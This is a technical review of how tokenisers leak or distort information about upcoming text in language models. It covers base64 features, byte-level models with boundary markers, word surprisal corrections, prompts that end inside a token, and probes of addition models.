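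It is less clear whether the model itself has a separate unit for digits in base64 or whether the autoencoder created one. Bricken and colleagues discuss this question for features that respond to one token in one context, such as "the" in physics texts. The autoencoder's training penalises active features, so it may merge "this is the word *the*" and "this is physics" into a single feature even if the model represents them separately. Bricken and colleagues think the model also has a reason to combine them, because it can only add the effects of separate features, while a combined feature allows sharper predictions.

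The same reasoning applies to digits. A general base64 feature raises the scores of all the usual fragments, including digits. After a lone digit, the model would have to cancel the increase for digits, unless it used a separate feature that didn't raise their scores.

The geometry fits this picture. The autoencoder calculates the activation of feature i as

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ),

where x is the MLP's activation vector, b is the constant vector from the reconstruction formula, cᵢ is a fixed number and the vector wᵢ determines what the feature responds to. The directions dᵢ, which determine what a feature adds to the reconstruction, are close together for the three base64 features. The vectors wᵢ are also similar but point further apart, which helps the autoencoder decide which of the three should fire.

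Bricken and colleagues use the digit feature to argue for revising the theory of how models store features. Earlier work pictured feature directions as spread out roughly evenly, but the base64 features suggest that directions with similar effects cluster together. If the tokeniser explanation is correct, the tokeniser causes some of the fine structure within the base64 cluster.

### What other tokenisers should do

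The explanation can be tested because it makes different predictions for tokenisers that treat digits differently. Singh and Strouse list PaLM, Llama 1 and 2, and Mistral among the models that give every digit its own token. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) adds the Qwen models. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have tokens for all numbers of one, two or three digits. According to *IGC* (2025), a paper on arithmetic, Llama 3.1 splits numbers into groups of three digits, with a shorter group only at the end of a number when one or two digits remain.

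For base64 made from random bytes, and again assuming that letters and digits never share a token, this gives:

| How the tokeniser splits digits | Chance of a digit after a one-digit token | After a two-digit token | After a three-digit token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | 15.6% | (no such token) | (no such token) |
| Up to three, from the left | 0% | 0% | 15.6% |
| BPE without a digit rule | about 3% at most | depends on the merges | depends on the merges |

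When every digit is a separate token, a token boundary follows each digit whatever the next character is, so the boundary gives no information about that character. A well-trained model should therefore give a 15.6 per cent probability to another digit, as would a reader who saw only the text. An autoencoder might still find a separate feature for digits in base64, but that feature should not push the probability below this level. If a model such as Llama 2 gave digits a lower probability on random base64, the tokeniser could not be the cause.

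One would have to measure this against the text-only baseline, not the letter feature. Even when every digit has its own token, letter tokens can still leak information, because the end of a letter token makes a digit more likely to come next. Comparing the two features could therefore show lower weights for digits after a digit than after a letter, even in a model where digit tokens reveal nothing about upcoming text.

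Tokenisers that group up to three digits allow a sharper test within a single model. A token such as `8` or `84` occurs only at the end of a run of digits, so the next character cannot be a digit. A token such as `847` has already reached the three-digit limit, so the next character is a digit with the usual probability of 15.6 per cent. A model that had learned about digits in the base64 text itself would have no reason to treat `84` and `847` so differently.

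But a sparse autoencoder may not find this distinction. In random base64, 84.4 per cent of the digit tokens would have one digit, 13.2 per cent two and 2.4 per cent three, so digits after a three-digit token such as `847` may be too rare to get a feature of their own. It would be easier to feed the model random base64 and measure the probability it gives to digits after each kind of token.

A few tokenisers group digits in threes from the right, which changes what can follow a lone digit. It can begin a longer number, as in `1`, `000`, but only if the number of digits after it is a multiple of three. In random base64, the probability that the next character is a digit is then (10/64)³, or 0.4 per cent. A model using such a tokeniser should give digits very little probability after a lone digit, and should put that probability on full groups of three.

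No one appears to have published a test of these predictions or replicated the digit feature. Even in the original paper, the evidence of a counterpart in model B is for the letter feature, which matches the feature B/1/2165 with a correlation of 0.85. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and reported that the main results seemed to hold, but the summary of his work that accompanies the paper does not mention base64. Later work supports the general mechanism. For example, *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that BPE boundaries leak information about future bytes.

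Base64 features have also been found in other models. Anthropic had already found a base64 neuron in earlier one-layer models with a different activation function. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, lists a base64 feature in Llama 3.1 8B that fires on long runs of base64 characters, such as those in encryption key files. The feature's automatically written description does not distinguish letters from digits. Since Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left, it would be a good model for comparing `84` with `847`.

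## Byte-level models that are told where tokens end

The tokeniser explanation of the base64 features rests on logit weights and the known behaviour of BPE. A more direct test would compare predictions of the same text with and without knowledge of the token boundaries. This is hard with a token-based model, which cannot read a token without also learning where it ends. A byte-level model reads and predicts single bytes (one per letter in English), so researchers can add the boundaries as a separate input. Gigant, Peng and Quesnelle (2026) ran this experiment in *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training*.

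### Start markers and end markers

Gigant and colleagues listed seven possible reasons why token-based models learn more efficiently than byte-level ones, then imitated the effects one by one in a byte-level model. Two of the reasons concern boundaries. The end of a token might leak information about the bytes that follow, and boundaries of any kind might help a model by dividing the text into meaningful units.

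The models had 1.7 billion parameters and the Llama 3 architecture. They trained on the bytes of fineweb-edu, a mostly English collection of educational web pages. The researchers also ran the Llama 3 tokeniser over the text, and its tokens averaged 4.75 bytes. The baseline model received only the bytes. A second model also received a marker at each byte showing whether a token started there, and a third received a marker showing whether a token ended there. The second and third models turned the marker into a vector and added it to the byte's vector. All three models predicted the next byte, and their loss was the average number of bits per byte on held-out text.

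An example from *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* shows why the two markers differ. Its tokeniser keeps "tokens" as one token but splits "tokenization" into `token`, `ization`. The markers for the beginning of "tokenization" are:

| | t | o | k | e | n | i | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| End marker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

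After reading the "n", the model has to predict the next letter. The end marker on the "n" rules out an "s", because the tokeniser would have kept "tokens" whole. The start marker on the "n" doesn't rule it out, because it is 0 here and would also be 0 in "tokens". With start markers, the boundary is marked on the "i", so the model receives that information only together with the letter it was supposed to predict.

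A missing end marker is informative too. Gigant and colleagues point out that pre-tokenisation always puts a token boundary before whitespace. So if a letter has no end marker, the next character cannot be a space. At 4.75 bytes per token, almost four bytes in five have no end marker, so the model can very often rule out a space, the most common character in English text.

Both kinds of marker lowered the loss on held-out text, and end markers lowered it more. The two models received the same boundaries and differed only in when they received them, so the extra gain from end markers is good evidence of a leak. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no exact figure for the gain. It also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from simple information about spaces and how much from subtler clues, such as the missing "s" after "token".

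In a second experiment, the researchers trained the models with markers for the first 50,000 of 100,000 steps and without them for the rest. They always measured loss on held-out text without markers. Start markers still improved the model, which suggests that they had helped it learn something lasting about the structure of text. End markers did not, and Gigant and colleagues think the model had probably come to rely on them too much. A leak should have this effect, because a model that receives part of the answer in the marker gets less training in predicting it from the text.

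Part of the failure may have a simpler explanation. The paper does not specify what the models received in place of the markers. If it was a 0 at every byte, the model trained with end markers would have treated each 0 as a sign that no space comes next, even at the end of a word. Missing start markers would do less harm, because a model can usually tell from the bytes it has already read where a token started.

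Gigant and colleagues name several limits. They used some of their interventions, including the boundary markers, for only the first 50,000 steps, and the effects might grow or shrink over a full training run. They tested each effect separately, but the effects probably interact in a token-based model. Boundaries may help more or less at other model sizes, or in languages whose tokens match meaningful parts of words less well than English tokens do.

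The experiment shows that token ends carry information about upcoming text and that a model of realistic size learns to use it. A token-based model receives the same information through the identity of each token, so using it should lower that model's loss too. But Gigant and colleagues measured only the loss, not hidden states or features. Their result makes the tokeniser explanation of the base64 digit feature more plausible, but it does not show whether that feature, or any other feature of a token-based model, depends on the leak.

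*You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* treats the leak as a problem to remove. Its models have 147 million parameters and process text as bytes in their outer layers and in larger chunks in the middle. One version took its chunks from a BPE tokeniser. The tokeniser's boundaries would have given this version an unfair advantage in predicting the next byte, so the researchers moved every end marker one byte to the right, which effectively turns it into a start marker.

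With the moved markers, the model reached 1.299 bits per byte on held-out web text, compared with 1.376 for a model with evenly spaced boundaries. So BPE boundaries seem to help even without the information in the end markers, as in the experiment by Gigant and colleagues. This comparison isolates the effect less well than theirs, however, because the boundaries here also determine where the middle layers are applied. The paper reports no score for unmoved markers, which would have shown how much the leak improved the model's predictions.

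### Splitting text without knowing what comes next

Gigant and colleagues' claim that start markers do not leak future bytes is only approximately true for BPE. A condition that Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024) set for their own model in *Byte Latent Transformer* helps explain why.

The Byte Latent Transformer is a byte-level model from Meta that groups bytes into *patches* and runs its largest component once per patch. A small byte-level model estimates how uncertain each next byte is, and a new patch starts where the uncertainty is high. When the model generates text, it has to decide whether a new patch starts before any later bytes exist. The rule for splitting text must therefore satisfy

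f(x₁…xᵢ₋₁) = the first i − 1 entries of f(x₁…xₙ),

where f marks each byte with a 1 if it starts a patch and a 0 if it does not. In other words, splitting the beginning of a text on its own must give the same result as splitting the whole text and keeping only the markers for the beginning. Pagnoni and colleagues call this *incremental patching*, and they point out that BPE does not satisfy it.

The toy tokeniser with the merges t+h, e+r and th+e, in that order, shows how start markers from BPE can leak the next letter. It turns "the" into the single token `the`, with start markers 1, 0, 0, and "there" into `th`, `er`, `e`, with start markers 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The first three letters are the same, but the third marker is different. A model that received a start marker on the first "e" of "there" could predict with certainty that the next letter is "r", because otherwise the "e" would have joined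 the `th`.

Conversely, a tokeniser can satisfy the condition and still leak. The longest-match tokeniser for the two-letter text, with the vocabulary `AA`, `A` and `B`, pairs up the A's in each run from the left and starts a new token at every B. It satisfies the condition because its start markers depend only on the letters so far, but an end marker on an unpaired A still reveals that a B follows. The condition protects a model that receives a boundary marker only when the next patch starts, whereas a token-based model also has information about where the current token ends.

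Pagnoni and colleagues mention that BPE could be made incremental by inserting a special symbol at each boundary, though this would make sequences longer. In *Breaking the Token Ceiling*, Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained byte-level models on text with such a symbol after every Llama 3 token. Their models have to predict the symbol, just as they predict the bytes.

One of their examples is the word "Tiramisu", which the tokeniser splits into `T`, `iram`, `isu`. In a simplified version of the model's predictions after `iram`, the only tokens that begin with "is" are `isu`, with a probability of 0.5, and `isk` and `is`, with 0.125 each. After reading "is", a model should therefore give a probability of 2/3 to "u", 1/6 to "k" and 1/6 to the end-of-token symbol.

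If the symbol comes next, it rules out the tokens `isu` and `isk`. But predicting a symbol with a probability of 1/6 adds log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits to the loss, which is exactly the amount of information that the boundary provides. In the experiment by Gigant and colleagues, the model received this information without having to predict the marker, so its lower loss doesn't mean that it modelled the text better.

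Marathe and colleagues extrapolated their results to unlimited training compute. For models trained directly on text, they predict a loss of 0.8891 bits per byte with the symbols and 0.8967 without them. They attribute the small improvement to extra computation, since the symbols make the model do about 31 per cent more computation on the same text. They also warn against using bits per byte to compare models that split text differently. In their experiments, some byte-level models had a lower loss than a token-based model but did worse on benchmarks.

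### Bolmo's one-byte lookahead

Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues deliberately let Bolmo, a byte-level model from the Allen Institute for AI and its academic partners, use upcoming text to place boundaries. *Bolmo* (2025) describes how they built it from Olmo 3, an existing token-based model with 7 billion parameters. A small network processes the bytes, a boundary predictor groups them into patches, and the large transformer from Olmo 3 processes one vector per patch. Another small network then predicts the next bytes. The large transformer had learned to work with tokens, so it helped if the patches matched the original tokeniser's tokens.

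Earlier models of this type decided on each boundary using only the bytes so far. Minixhofer and colleagues explain why this cannot reproduce a tokeniser's choices. A typical tokeniser splits " Hello Wor!" into ` Hello`, ` Wor`, `!`, but " Hello World!" into ` Hello`, ` World`, `!`. The two texts are identical up to the "r", but only the first has a boundary after it. A predictor that uses only the text up to that point must make the same choice both times, so it will get one wrong.

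Bolmo's boundary predictor therefore also uses the next byte. If eₜ is the vector for byte t, the predictor gives the position after it the score

pₜ = ½ (1 − cos(W₁eₜ₊₁, W₂eₜ)),

where W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors. The score is between 0 and 1, and a patch ends after byte t if it is above a threshold. Minixhofer and colleagues trained the predictor on the tokeniser's own boundaries, and it quickly reached an accuracy of over 99 per cent.

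The baseline for that figure is 77 per cent, which a predictor that never placed a boundary would score because Bolmo's training data has about 4.4 bytes per token. An error rate of 1 per cent of bytes would also mean about one error for every 23 tokens. But Haltiuk (2026), in *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries*, used a measure that gives no credit for correctly leaving out a boundary, and also found that Bolmo's boundaries barely differ from the tokeniser's. He describes his measurements as preliminary and gives no figure.

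Bolmo's accuracy also helps to estimate how much start markers can leak. A start marker indicates whether there is a boundary before the byte the model has just read, and Bolmo's predictor predicts this from the bytes read so far. If it is right at least 99 per cent of the time, the remaining uncertainty is at most 0.08 bits per byte on average (a calculation not in the paper). The true figure is probably lower, since a small network will make some avoidable mistakes. Cases such as "there" in the toy example, where a boundary depends on text further ahead, should therefore be uncommon in practice, at least for Olmo's tokeniser. Minixhofer and colleagues also found that one byte of lookahead was largely sufficient.

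They also compared the predictor with versions that could not see the next byte. Predicting the start of a token was accurate, but each patch then included the first byte of the next token, so the patch in "flowerbed" would be "flowerb" instead of "flower". Predicting the end of a token gave patches that suited the large transformer, but was much harder. The version with lookahead did better on benchmarks than either. Its advantage doesn't measure the value of the leak, because the large transformer came from a token-based model and would have benefited from familiar patches anyway.

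When Bolmo generates text, the next byte does not exist yet, so its final network predicts each byte together with whether a patch ends after it. This doubles the number of possible outputs from 256 to 512. As with a token-based model, the leak affects Bolmo only when it reads a prompt, so its hidden states for that prompt may contain information about the next byte. Anyone using a byte-level model as a control for tokeniser leaks should check how it places its boundaries.

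With a yes-or-no boundary, Bolmo leaks at most one bit about the next byte. Some earlier models instead learned their boundaries during training by passing the boundary score itself to later layers. Minixhofer and colleagues decided against this for Bolmo. The score is usually stored as a 16-bit number, and 8 bits are enough to identify any byte. Since the boundary predictor has access to the next byte, training could lead it to encode that byte in the score, and the final network could then read the byte from the score instead of predicting it.

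## Spaces, word ends and prompts cut in the wrong place

In English, a token often ends where a word ends, but the token itself doesn't show that the word is over. Most current tokenisers attach each space to the front of the next word, so "I was a mat in France" becomes `I`, ` was`, ` a`, ` mat`, ` in`, ` France`. Only the next token shows whether the word ends after ` mat`. It could be ` in`, which starts a new word, or `ron`, which turns "mat" into "matron".

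The boundary after ` mat` can still leak something about the next letters, but it doesn't show whether a space comes next. Here, researchers risk assuming that the model has information about the upcoming text when it doesn't.

### The probability of a word

*Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) showed how this distorts *surprisal*, a common measure in the study of reading. A word's surprisal is −log P(the word | the words before it). According to surprisal theory, people take longer to read words with higher surprisal, and psycholinguists test this with probabilities from language models. Interpretability researchers also compare word probabilities, for example in pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

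The usual way to calculate a word's probability is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of "matron" is then P(` mat`) × P(`ron` | ` mat`), which cannot be larger than P(` mat`). So this method always rates "mat" at least as likely as "matron", even after "I was a", where "matron" makes far more sense. This happens because P(` mat`) also includes all the texts in which the word continues.

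For the same reason, the probabilities of all possible words can add up to more than 1. Oh and Schuler prove this with an extreme case. If ` mat` is certain to come next and `ron` is certain to follow it, the usual method gives both "mat" and "matron" a probability of 1.

Their correction counts the space after a word as part of the word, instead of the space before it. If c is the text so far and w the next word, then

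corrected P(w | c) = P(w | c) × P(space next | c, w) / P(space next | c),

where P(space next) adds up the probabilities of all tokens that begin with a space. Under this formula, one-token words together have the probability that a word ends after its first token, two-token words the probability that it ends after its second, and so on. These probabilities add up to one.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that after "I was a", the token ` mat` has a probability of 0.1. After ` mat`, `ron` has a probability of 0.9, ` in` has 0.05, and other tokens that begin with a space share the remaining 0.05. Suppose also that a space is certain to follow "a", "matron" and "in".

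| Word | Usual probability | Usual surprisal | Corrected probability | Corrected surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "mat" | 0.10 | 3.3 bits | 0.01 | 6.6 bits |
| "matron" | 0.09 | 3.5 bits | 0.09 | 3.5 bits |
| "in" after "mat" | 0.05 | 4.3 bits | 0.50 | 1.0 bit |

The usual method gives "mat" and "matron" a total probability of 0.19, although both begin with a token whose probability is only 0.1. It also makes "in" look surprising, because `ron` is so likely that it leaves little probability for ` in`. The correction keeps the surprisal of "mat in" at 7.6 bits but moves 3.3 of them from "in" to "mat", the word that was out of place.

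Pimentel and Meister (2024) independently arrived at the same correction in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*. They point out that tokenisers that mark the ends of words don't need it, but those of GPT-2, Pythia and Mistral do.

In a self-paced reading experiment, each key press reveals one word, so someone who sees "mat" knows that the next press will bring a new word and not "ron". In eye-tracking experiments, readers can usually see the next space out of the corner of their eye. This is the reverse of a tokeniser leak, because the readers have information about where the word ends that the model lacks.

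### What the correction changes

Oh and Schuler first tested the correction on garden-path sentences, which readers initially misinterpret. In a sentence such as "After the guests left the room turned quiet", "the room" looks like the object of "left" until the reader reaches "turned". A comma after "left" prevents the mistake. The garden-path effect is the extra reading time at "turned" and the next two words when the comma is missing.

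They used 995,814 reading times from other sentences to estimate how reading time depends on GPT-2's surprisal. From this they predicted reading times for 24 garden-path sentences with and without the comma. The correction reduced the predicted effect at both words after "turned". The reduction was significant at the 5 per cent level for every size of GPT-2, except for GPT-2 Large at the second word. The paper shows the size of the reduction only in a graph.

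GPT-2 gives a comma after "room" a high probability, so it gives a space there a low one. The usual method adds the space's surprisal to "turned", while the correction adds it to "room". The predicted effect at "turned" did not shrink, because reading times also depend on the surprisal of the previous word, which had risen. Earlier studies had found that surprisal underestimates how much these sentences slow people down, and the correction makes the underestimate larger.

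The second experiment used ordinary stories and newspaper editorials, with 384,905 self-paced reading times and 98,115 eye-tracking measurements. Corrected surprisal from the Pythia models predicted both less well than uncorrected surprisal. The difference was largest for models early in training, and after 1,000 training batches it was significant at the 0.1 per cent level on both datasets.

Pimentel and Meister found the opposite. With fully trained GPT-2 and Pythia models, the correction slightly improved predictions of reading times on four datasets, including the two that Oh and Schuler used. The improvement was significant for only a few individual models, but it was significant on each dataset when they analysed all the models together. Oh and Schuler suspect that the results differ because the two teams used different statistical models. Neither result shows whether the correction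 is right, since word probabilities that add up to more than one are wrong however well they predict reading times.

Other work now uses the correction, such as *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026). *On the Proper Treatment of Tokenization in Psycholinguistics* (2024) goes further and defines surprisal for any stretch of characters. *Stochastic Estimation of Transduced Language Models* (2026) recalculated GPT-2's word surprisals for an eye-tracking corpus with a new estimation method, and found no evidence that the new values predicted reading times better or worse than the old ones.

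A similar problem arises when researchers read hidden states at the last token of each word. Whether ` mat` is the last token of its word depends on the next token, which the model has not yet received. If researchers label these hidden states with the finished word, the labels contain information about the next token that the hidden states may lack.

### A prompt that ends in a space

A prompt that ends in a space has the opposite problem, because the token boundary gives false information about the next character. Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". GPT-2 assigned ` one` a probability of 0.98 and completed the proverb with "one-eyed man is king". When they added a space to the end of the prompt, GPT-2 assigned `one` a probability of 0.0000005 and continued with "ills of the world are seen".

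The extra space has no word to attach to, so the tokeniser makes it a separate token. In GPT-2's training data, the space before "one" is always part of ` one`, so a lone space token never comes before `one` or any other word. Hayase and colleagues explain that most tokenisers split longer runs of spaces so that the last space goes with the next word and the rest form a separate piece. For GPT-2, the next character after a lone space token is therefore another space or a line break, unless the text ends there, whereas someone who saw only the characters would expect a word.

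In ordinary text, this is a real tokeniser leak. Suppose a line of code starts with a token made of three spaces. Under the same rule, exactly one more space or line break must follow before the next visible character. A reader who saw only the characters could not tell whether the indentation would be four or eight spaces. When a typed prompt ends with those three spaces, however, the token ends there only because the user stopped typing.

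GPT-2's continuation "ills" breaks the rule too, because the tokeniser would have attached the space to that word. A lone space mid-sentence is so rare in the training data that GPT-2's prediction after one is probably not very meaningful. Some of the fall from 0.98 may therefore come from the unfamiliar input rather than a learned rule about spaces.

This matters for interpretability because researchers often read activations at the last token of a prompt, where the model predicts the next token. If the prompt about the blind ended in a space, a researcher might find no sign of "one" in the last token's hidden state and conclude that GPT-2 hasn't learned the proverb. If only some of the prompts in a dataset ended in a space, a probe could separate them from the rest using only the last token. Vieira and colleagues measured only GPT-2's output, so these consequences for hidden states are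 an inference.

### Cutting before or after tokenising

Whether the last token can leak anything depends on how a researcher prepares the data. They can tokenise the complete text and then cut the token sequence, or cut the text first and then tokenise what is left.

*Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that shows the difference. The Llama 3.2 tokeniser has a single token for ` processing` but splits ` processin` into ` process` and `in`. Suppose one text contains "natural language processing", another contains the dialect spelling "natural language processin'", and a researcher wants to cut both right after "processin".

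| Full text | Tokenise, then cut | Cut, then tokenise |
|---|---|---|
| "natural language processing" | impossible, because the cut would fall inside ` processing` | … ` process`, `in` |
| "natural language processin'" | … ` process`, `in` | … ` process`, `in` |

With the first method, the tokens ` process`, `in` appear only when no "g" follows, so the hidden part of the text affects the last token. A probe trained on such data could learn that "g" never comes next, although someone reading the characters would expect it. With the second method, both texts give the same tokens and therefore the same hidden state at the last token, so that state cannot contain any information about the hidden part beyond what the characters provide.

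When the cut falls on a token boundary in the full text, as in the second row, both methods give the same tokens. However, the set of texts that can produce those tokens differs between the methods.

The second method removes the leak from the data, but the model's predictions still reflect what it learned in training. After "natural language processin", Llama-3.2-1B assigned "g" a probability of 0.002. As a result, "natural language processing" was about 30 million times less probable with the forced boundary than with the standard tokenisation.

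Researchers who train sparse autoencoders on a tokenised corpus use the first method, and anyone who types a prompt and reads the last hidden state uses the second. A feature that lowers the score of "g" after ` process`, `in` would have the same logit weights in both cases, but it would help the model on the corpus and mislead it on the typed prompt.

### How common the problem is in current models

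Xu and colleagues call this the *partial token problem* and measured how often it could affect prompts that end in a complete word. English prompts are mostly safe if they don't end in a space. But tokens can cross word boundaries in Chinese and inside German compounds, and code often has consecutive punctuation marks that tokenisers merge.

The researchers tested the tokenisers of seven model families. In Chinese Wikipedia articles, 14 to 25 per cent of word ends fell inside a token. When German compounds and other words were divided into their parts, 3 to 38 per cent of the parts ended inside a token. In code, more than half of all punctuation marks ended inside a token, except with the tokeniser of Google's Gemma, where 16 to 33 per cent did.

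They then picked sentences with such a word end and asked models to repeat them. The prompt contained the full sentence and the start of the repetition, which stopped at the word end. For comparison, they moved the end of the prompt back to the previous token boundary. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B gave the correct continuation this often:

| Text | Prompt stops at the word end | Prompt stops at a token boundary |
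|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 15.4% | 93.9% |
| German | 16.4% | 89.5% |
| Code | 5.1% | 88.5% |

In one Chinese sentence, the words for "is" and "a" form a single token. When the prompt stopped after "is", Qwen3-32B skipped "a" and produced the noun. The other models' accuracy at word ends also fell by 61 to 96 percentage points. These figures cover only prompts that end inside a token, so the average loss over all Chinese or German prompts would be much smaller.

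Hayase and colleagues' sampling method, which allows for every possible token boundary, raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy to 100 per cent in all three domains. The model could therefore do the task, and the forced boundary caused the errors. This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' finding that models cope well with unusual cuts. Xu and colleagues point out that those cuts were in text the model only had to read, whereas here it has to produce a non-standard sequence itself.

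Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and often did worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger models have learned the tokeniser's patterns more thoroughly, so they assign even less probability to an impossible next token. This agrees with the proof by Phan and colleagues that more training does not remove the bias. To reduce the problem, DeepSeek randomly split some punctuation tokens when it trained its V3 model, but it published no comparison showing whether this helped.

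Hayase and colleagues cut English documents at random characters, usually inside a word. OLMo2-1B predicted the next character correctly 29.5 per cent of the time when they tokenised the prompt in the usual way, and 81.6 per cent of the time when they used their own method.

Chat users rarely run into the problem. *SuperBPE* (2025) notes that chat models usually have special tokens between the user's message and the reply, so no ordinary token can span the two. But tokenisers that join several words into one token, including the one that paper proposes, could also cause the problem in English prompts that end in a complete word.

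A space at the end of the prompt can also affect benchmark scores. Many multiple-choice tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. Some researchers add a space after the colon and look at tokens such as `A`, while others leave it out and look at ` A`, which includes the space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two methods on 15 models. On MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects, every model did better without the space in the prompt, by 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points. On HellaSwag, the gap for Qwen 2.5 72B was more than 11 points.

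The choice also changed which model came first on MMLU, from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the space in the prompt to Qwen 2.5 72B without it. These effects are much smaller than in the proverb example, probably because the test compares only the four answer letters, and the lone space makes all of them unlikely.

When *Mind the Gap* labelled the answers with numbers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.21 per cent with both methods. Its tokeniser never attaches a space to a digit, so both methods give the model the same tokens. A lone space is therefore normal before a number in this tokeniser, whereas in GPT-2's it means that neither a number nor a word comes next.

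## Digits of a sum that a model seems to know in advance

A tokeniser can also make a model appear to look ahead when no information about the upcoming text has reached it. For example, Llama 3 writes the answer to 347 + 231 as one token, `578`, while Google's Gemma 2 writes `5`, `7`, `8`. The final 8 is therefore part of the first token after the equals sign in Llama 3, but is the third token in Gemma 2. If a probe trained to read the last digit of the answer from the hidden state at the equals sign works on Llama 3 and fails on Gemma 2, that difference would not show that Llama 3 plans further ahead, because the probe has to predict only the next token in Llama 3.

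In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained their own small models to examine this effect. This let them tokenise the numbers in the question differently from the answer, which is impossible with a finished model such as Llama 3.

### Four ways to write the same sum

The models were transformers with four layers, four attention heads per layer, 256-dimensional hidden states and about 3.4 million parameters. They learned to add two numbers whose sum was at most 999. The vocabulary had 1,003 entries: the numbers from 0 to 999, a plus sign, an equals sign and a padding symbol. A number could therefore be a single token or three one-digit tokens, padded with zeros if necessary, without any change to the architecture. Only the answer tokens counted towards the training loss.

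In the main experiment, the researchers wrote the digits of each number in reverse, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The model then produces the units first, as people do when they add on paper. Because carries move from the units towards the larger digits, it never needs a carry from a digit it has yet to produce.

They trained each of the four combinations with ten random seeds and 18 settings of the learning rate and weight decay, for a total of 720 models. The table gives the average accuracy of each combination's five best saved models on 500 sums kept out of the training data.

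| Numbers in the question | Answer | Whole answer correct | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit by digit | Digit by digit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Digit by digit | One token | 98.9% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| One token each | Digit by digit | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| One token each | One token | 85.3% | 96.4% | 92.2% | 85.7% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude from the training curves of all ten seeds at the best setting that the tokenisation of the answer drives performance. Models that answered digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, however the question was tokenised, while models with one-token answers learned less reliably. The accuracies don't show this, because the two mixed combinations are almost equal, and among the models with one-token answers, changing only the question's tokenisation lowered accuracy from 98.9 to 85.3 per cent.

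The training loss may explain why. A model that guesses at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the whole answer right in either format. With separate digits, however, it chooses among ten options three times and gets feedback on each choice. With one token, it chooses once among 1,000 options. If it puts its probability on `573` when the answer is `578`, getting the first two digits right does not reduce the loss.

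### Reading the answer at the equals sign

The researchers then looked inside the models to test what they call the *minimal computation hypothesis*, that a model computes what it needs for the next token and is under no direct pressure to compute more. If this is right, a model that answers digit by digit should represent only the first digit of the answer at the equals sign, while a model that gives the answer as a single token should represent all three digits there.

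They ran 5,000 new sums through each of the five best models per combination and saved the hidden state at the equals sign after every layer. They used 80 per cent of the sums to train a separate linear probe for each layer and each digit of the answer, and tested the probes on the rest. Every digit from 0 to 9 is equally common in each place, so chance accuracy is about 10 per cent.

When the models answered digit by digit, the probes could read the units digit, which comes first in the reversed order. Their accuracy on the tens and hundreds digits stayed near chance at every layer. When the answer was one token, the probes could read all three digits by the last layer. The tokenisation of the question made little difference.

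Models that used one token per number were exceptions. In these models, the linear probe read the units digit poorly, and a probe with a hidden layer did much better. A third type of probe, which looks for digits arranged in a circle, failed altogether, although the models got most sums right.

There was another exception in models that read whole numbers and answered digit by digit. The more flexible probe scored above chance for the tens and hundreds in the second and third layers, but not in the last. Baeumel and colleagues think this probe was partly doing the addition itself, and point out that the linear probe found nothing there. But the model could also be preparing later digits in its middle layers. When it produces the second digit, attention can retrieve information from those layers at the equals sign, whereas the last layer's output is used only to predict the next token, so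 information stored for later would not need to remain there. The probe results alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Why this is not a tokeniser leak

In a sum, the equals sign is always a separate token, whatever the answer is, so the boundary after it has a probability of 1 and leaks zero bits. This differs from the digit feature in base64, where the tokeniser had probably used the next character to decide where the current token ended. The text-only baseline for sums is also as high as possible, because anyone who can read the question can work out every digit of the answer.

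The tokeniser determines how much of the answer the next token contains, so the same probe with the same labels can test two different things. If a model writes the whole answer as one token, a probe for the hundreds digit in the reversed order tests whether the hidden state contains part of the next token. If the model writes the answer digit by digit, the probe tests whether the hidden state contains a token that the model will produce two steps later, and only this second score measures foresight.

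A good probe score on the first kind of model is also less informative than it looks. If a model is about to give `578` a high probability, its last hidden state must contain enough information to distinguish that token from 999 others, and so to determine all three digits. The score shows only that this information is in a form the probe can use.

### When carries make later digits relevant

A model that writes the answer to 147 + 255 one digit at a time, in the usual order, has to start with the hundreds. It must already account for the carry from 7 + 5, which raises 4 + 5 to 10 and so makes the first digit 4 instead of 3. The loss at this point still depends only on the first digit, but the model cannot reliably get that digit right without processing the others.

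Baeumel and colleagues repeated the experiment in this order, with the four best models of each type. The models that answered digit by digit got every test sum right. The linear probes on their last layer now found later digits too:

| Numbers in the question | Second digit, reversed order | Second digit, usual order | Third digit, reversed order | Third digit, usual order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
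| Digit by digit | 11% | 29% | 10% | 13% |
| One token each | 12% | 69% | 18% | 56% |

The researchers see this as a by-product of getting the first digit right. This explanation fits the *breadcrumbs hypothesis* from earlier work on planning in language models, which holds that a hidden state contains information about later tokens because that information also helps with the current one. The second digit is easier to read from the hidden state than the third. This is expected because a carry into the hundreds always depends on the tens digits, but depends on the units digits only when the tens digits add up to 9.

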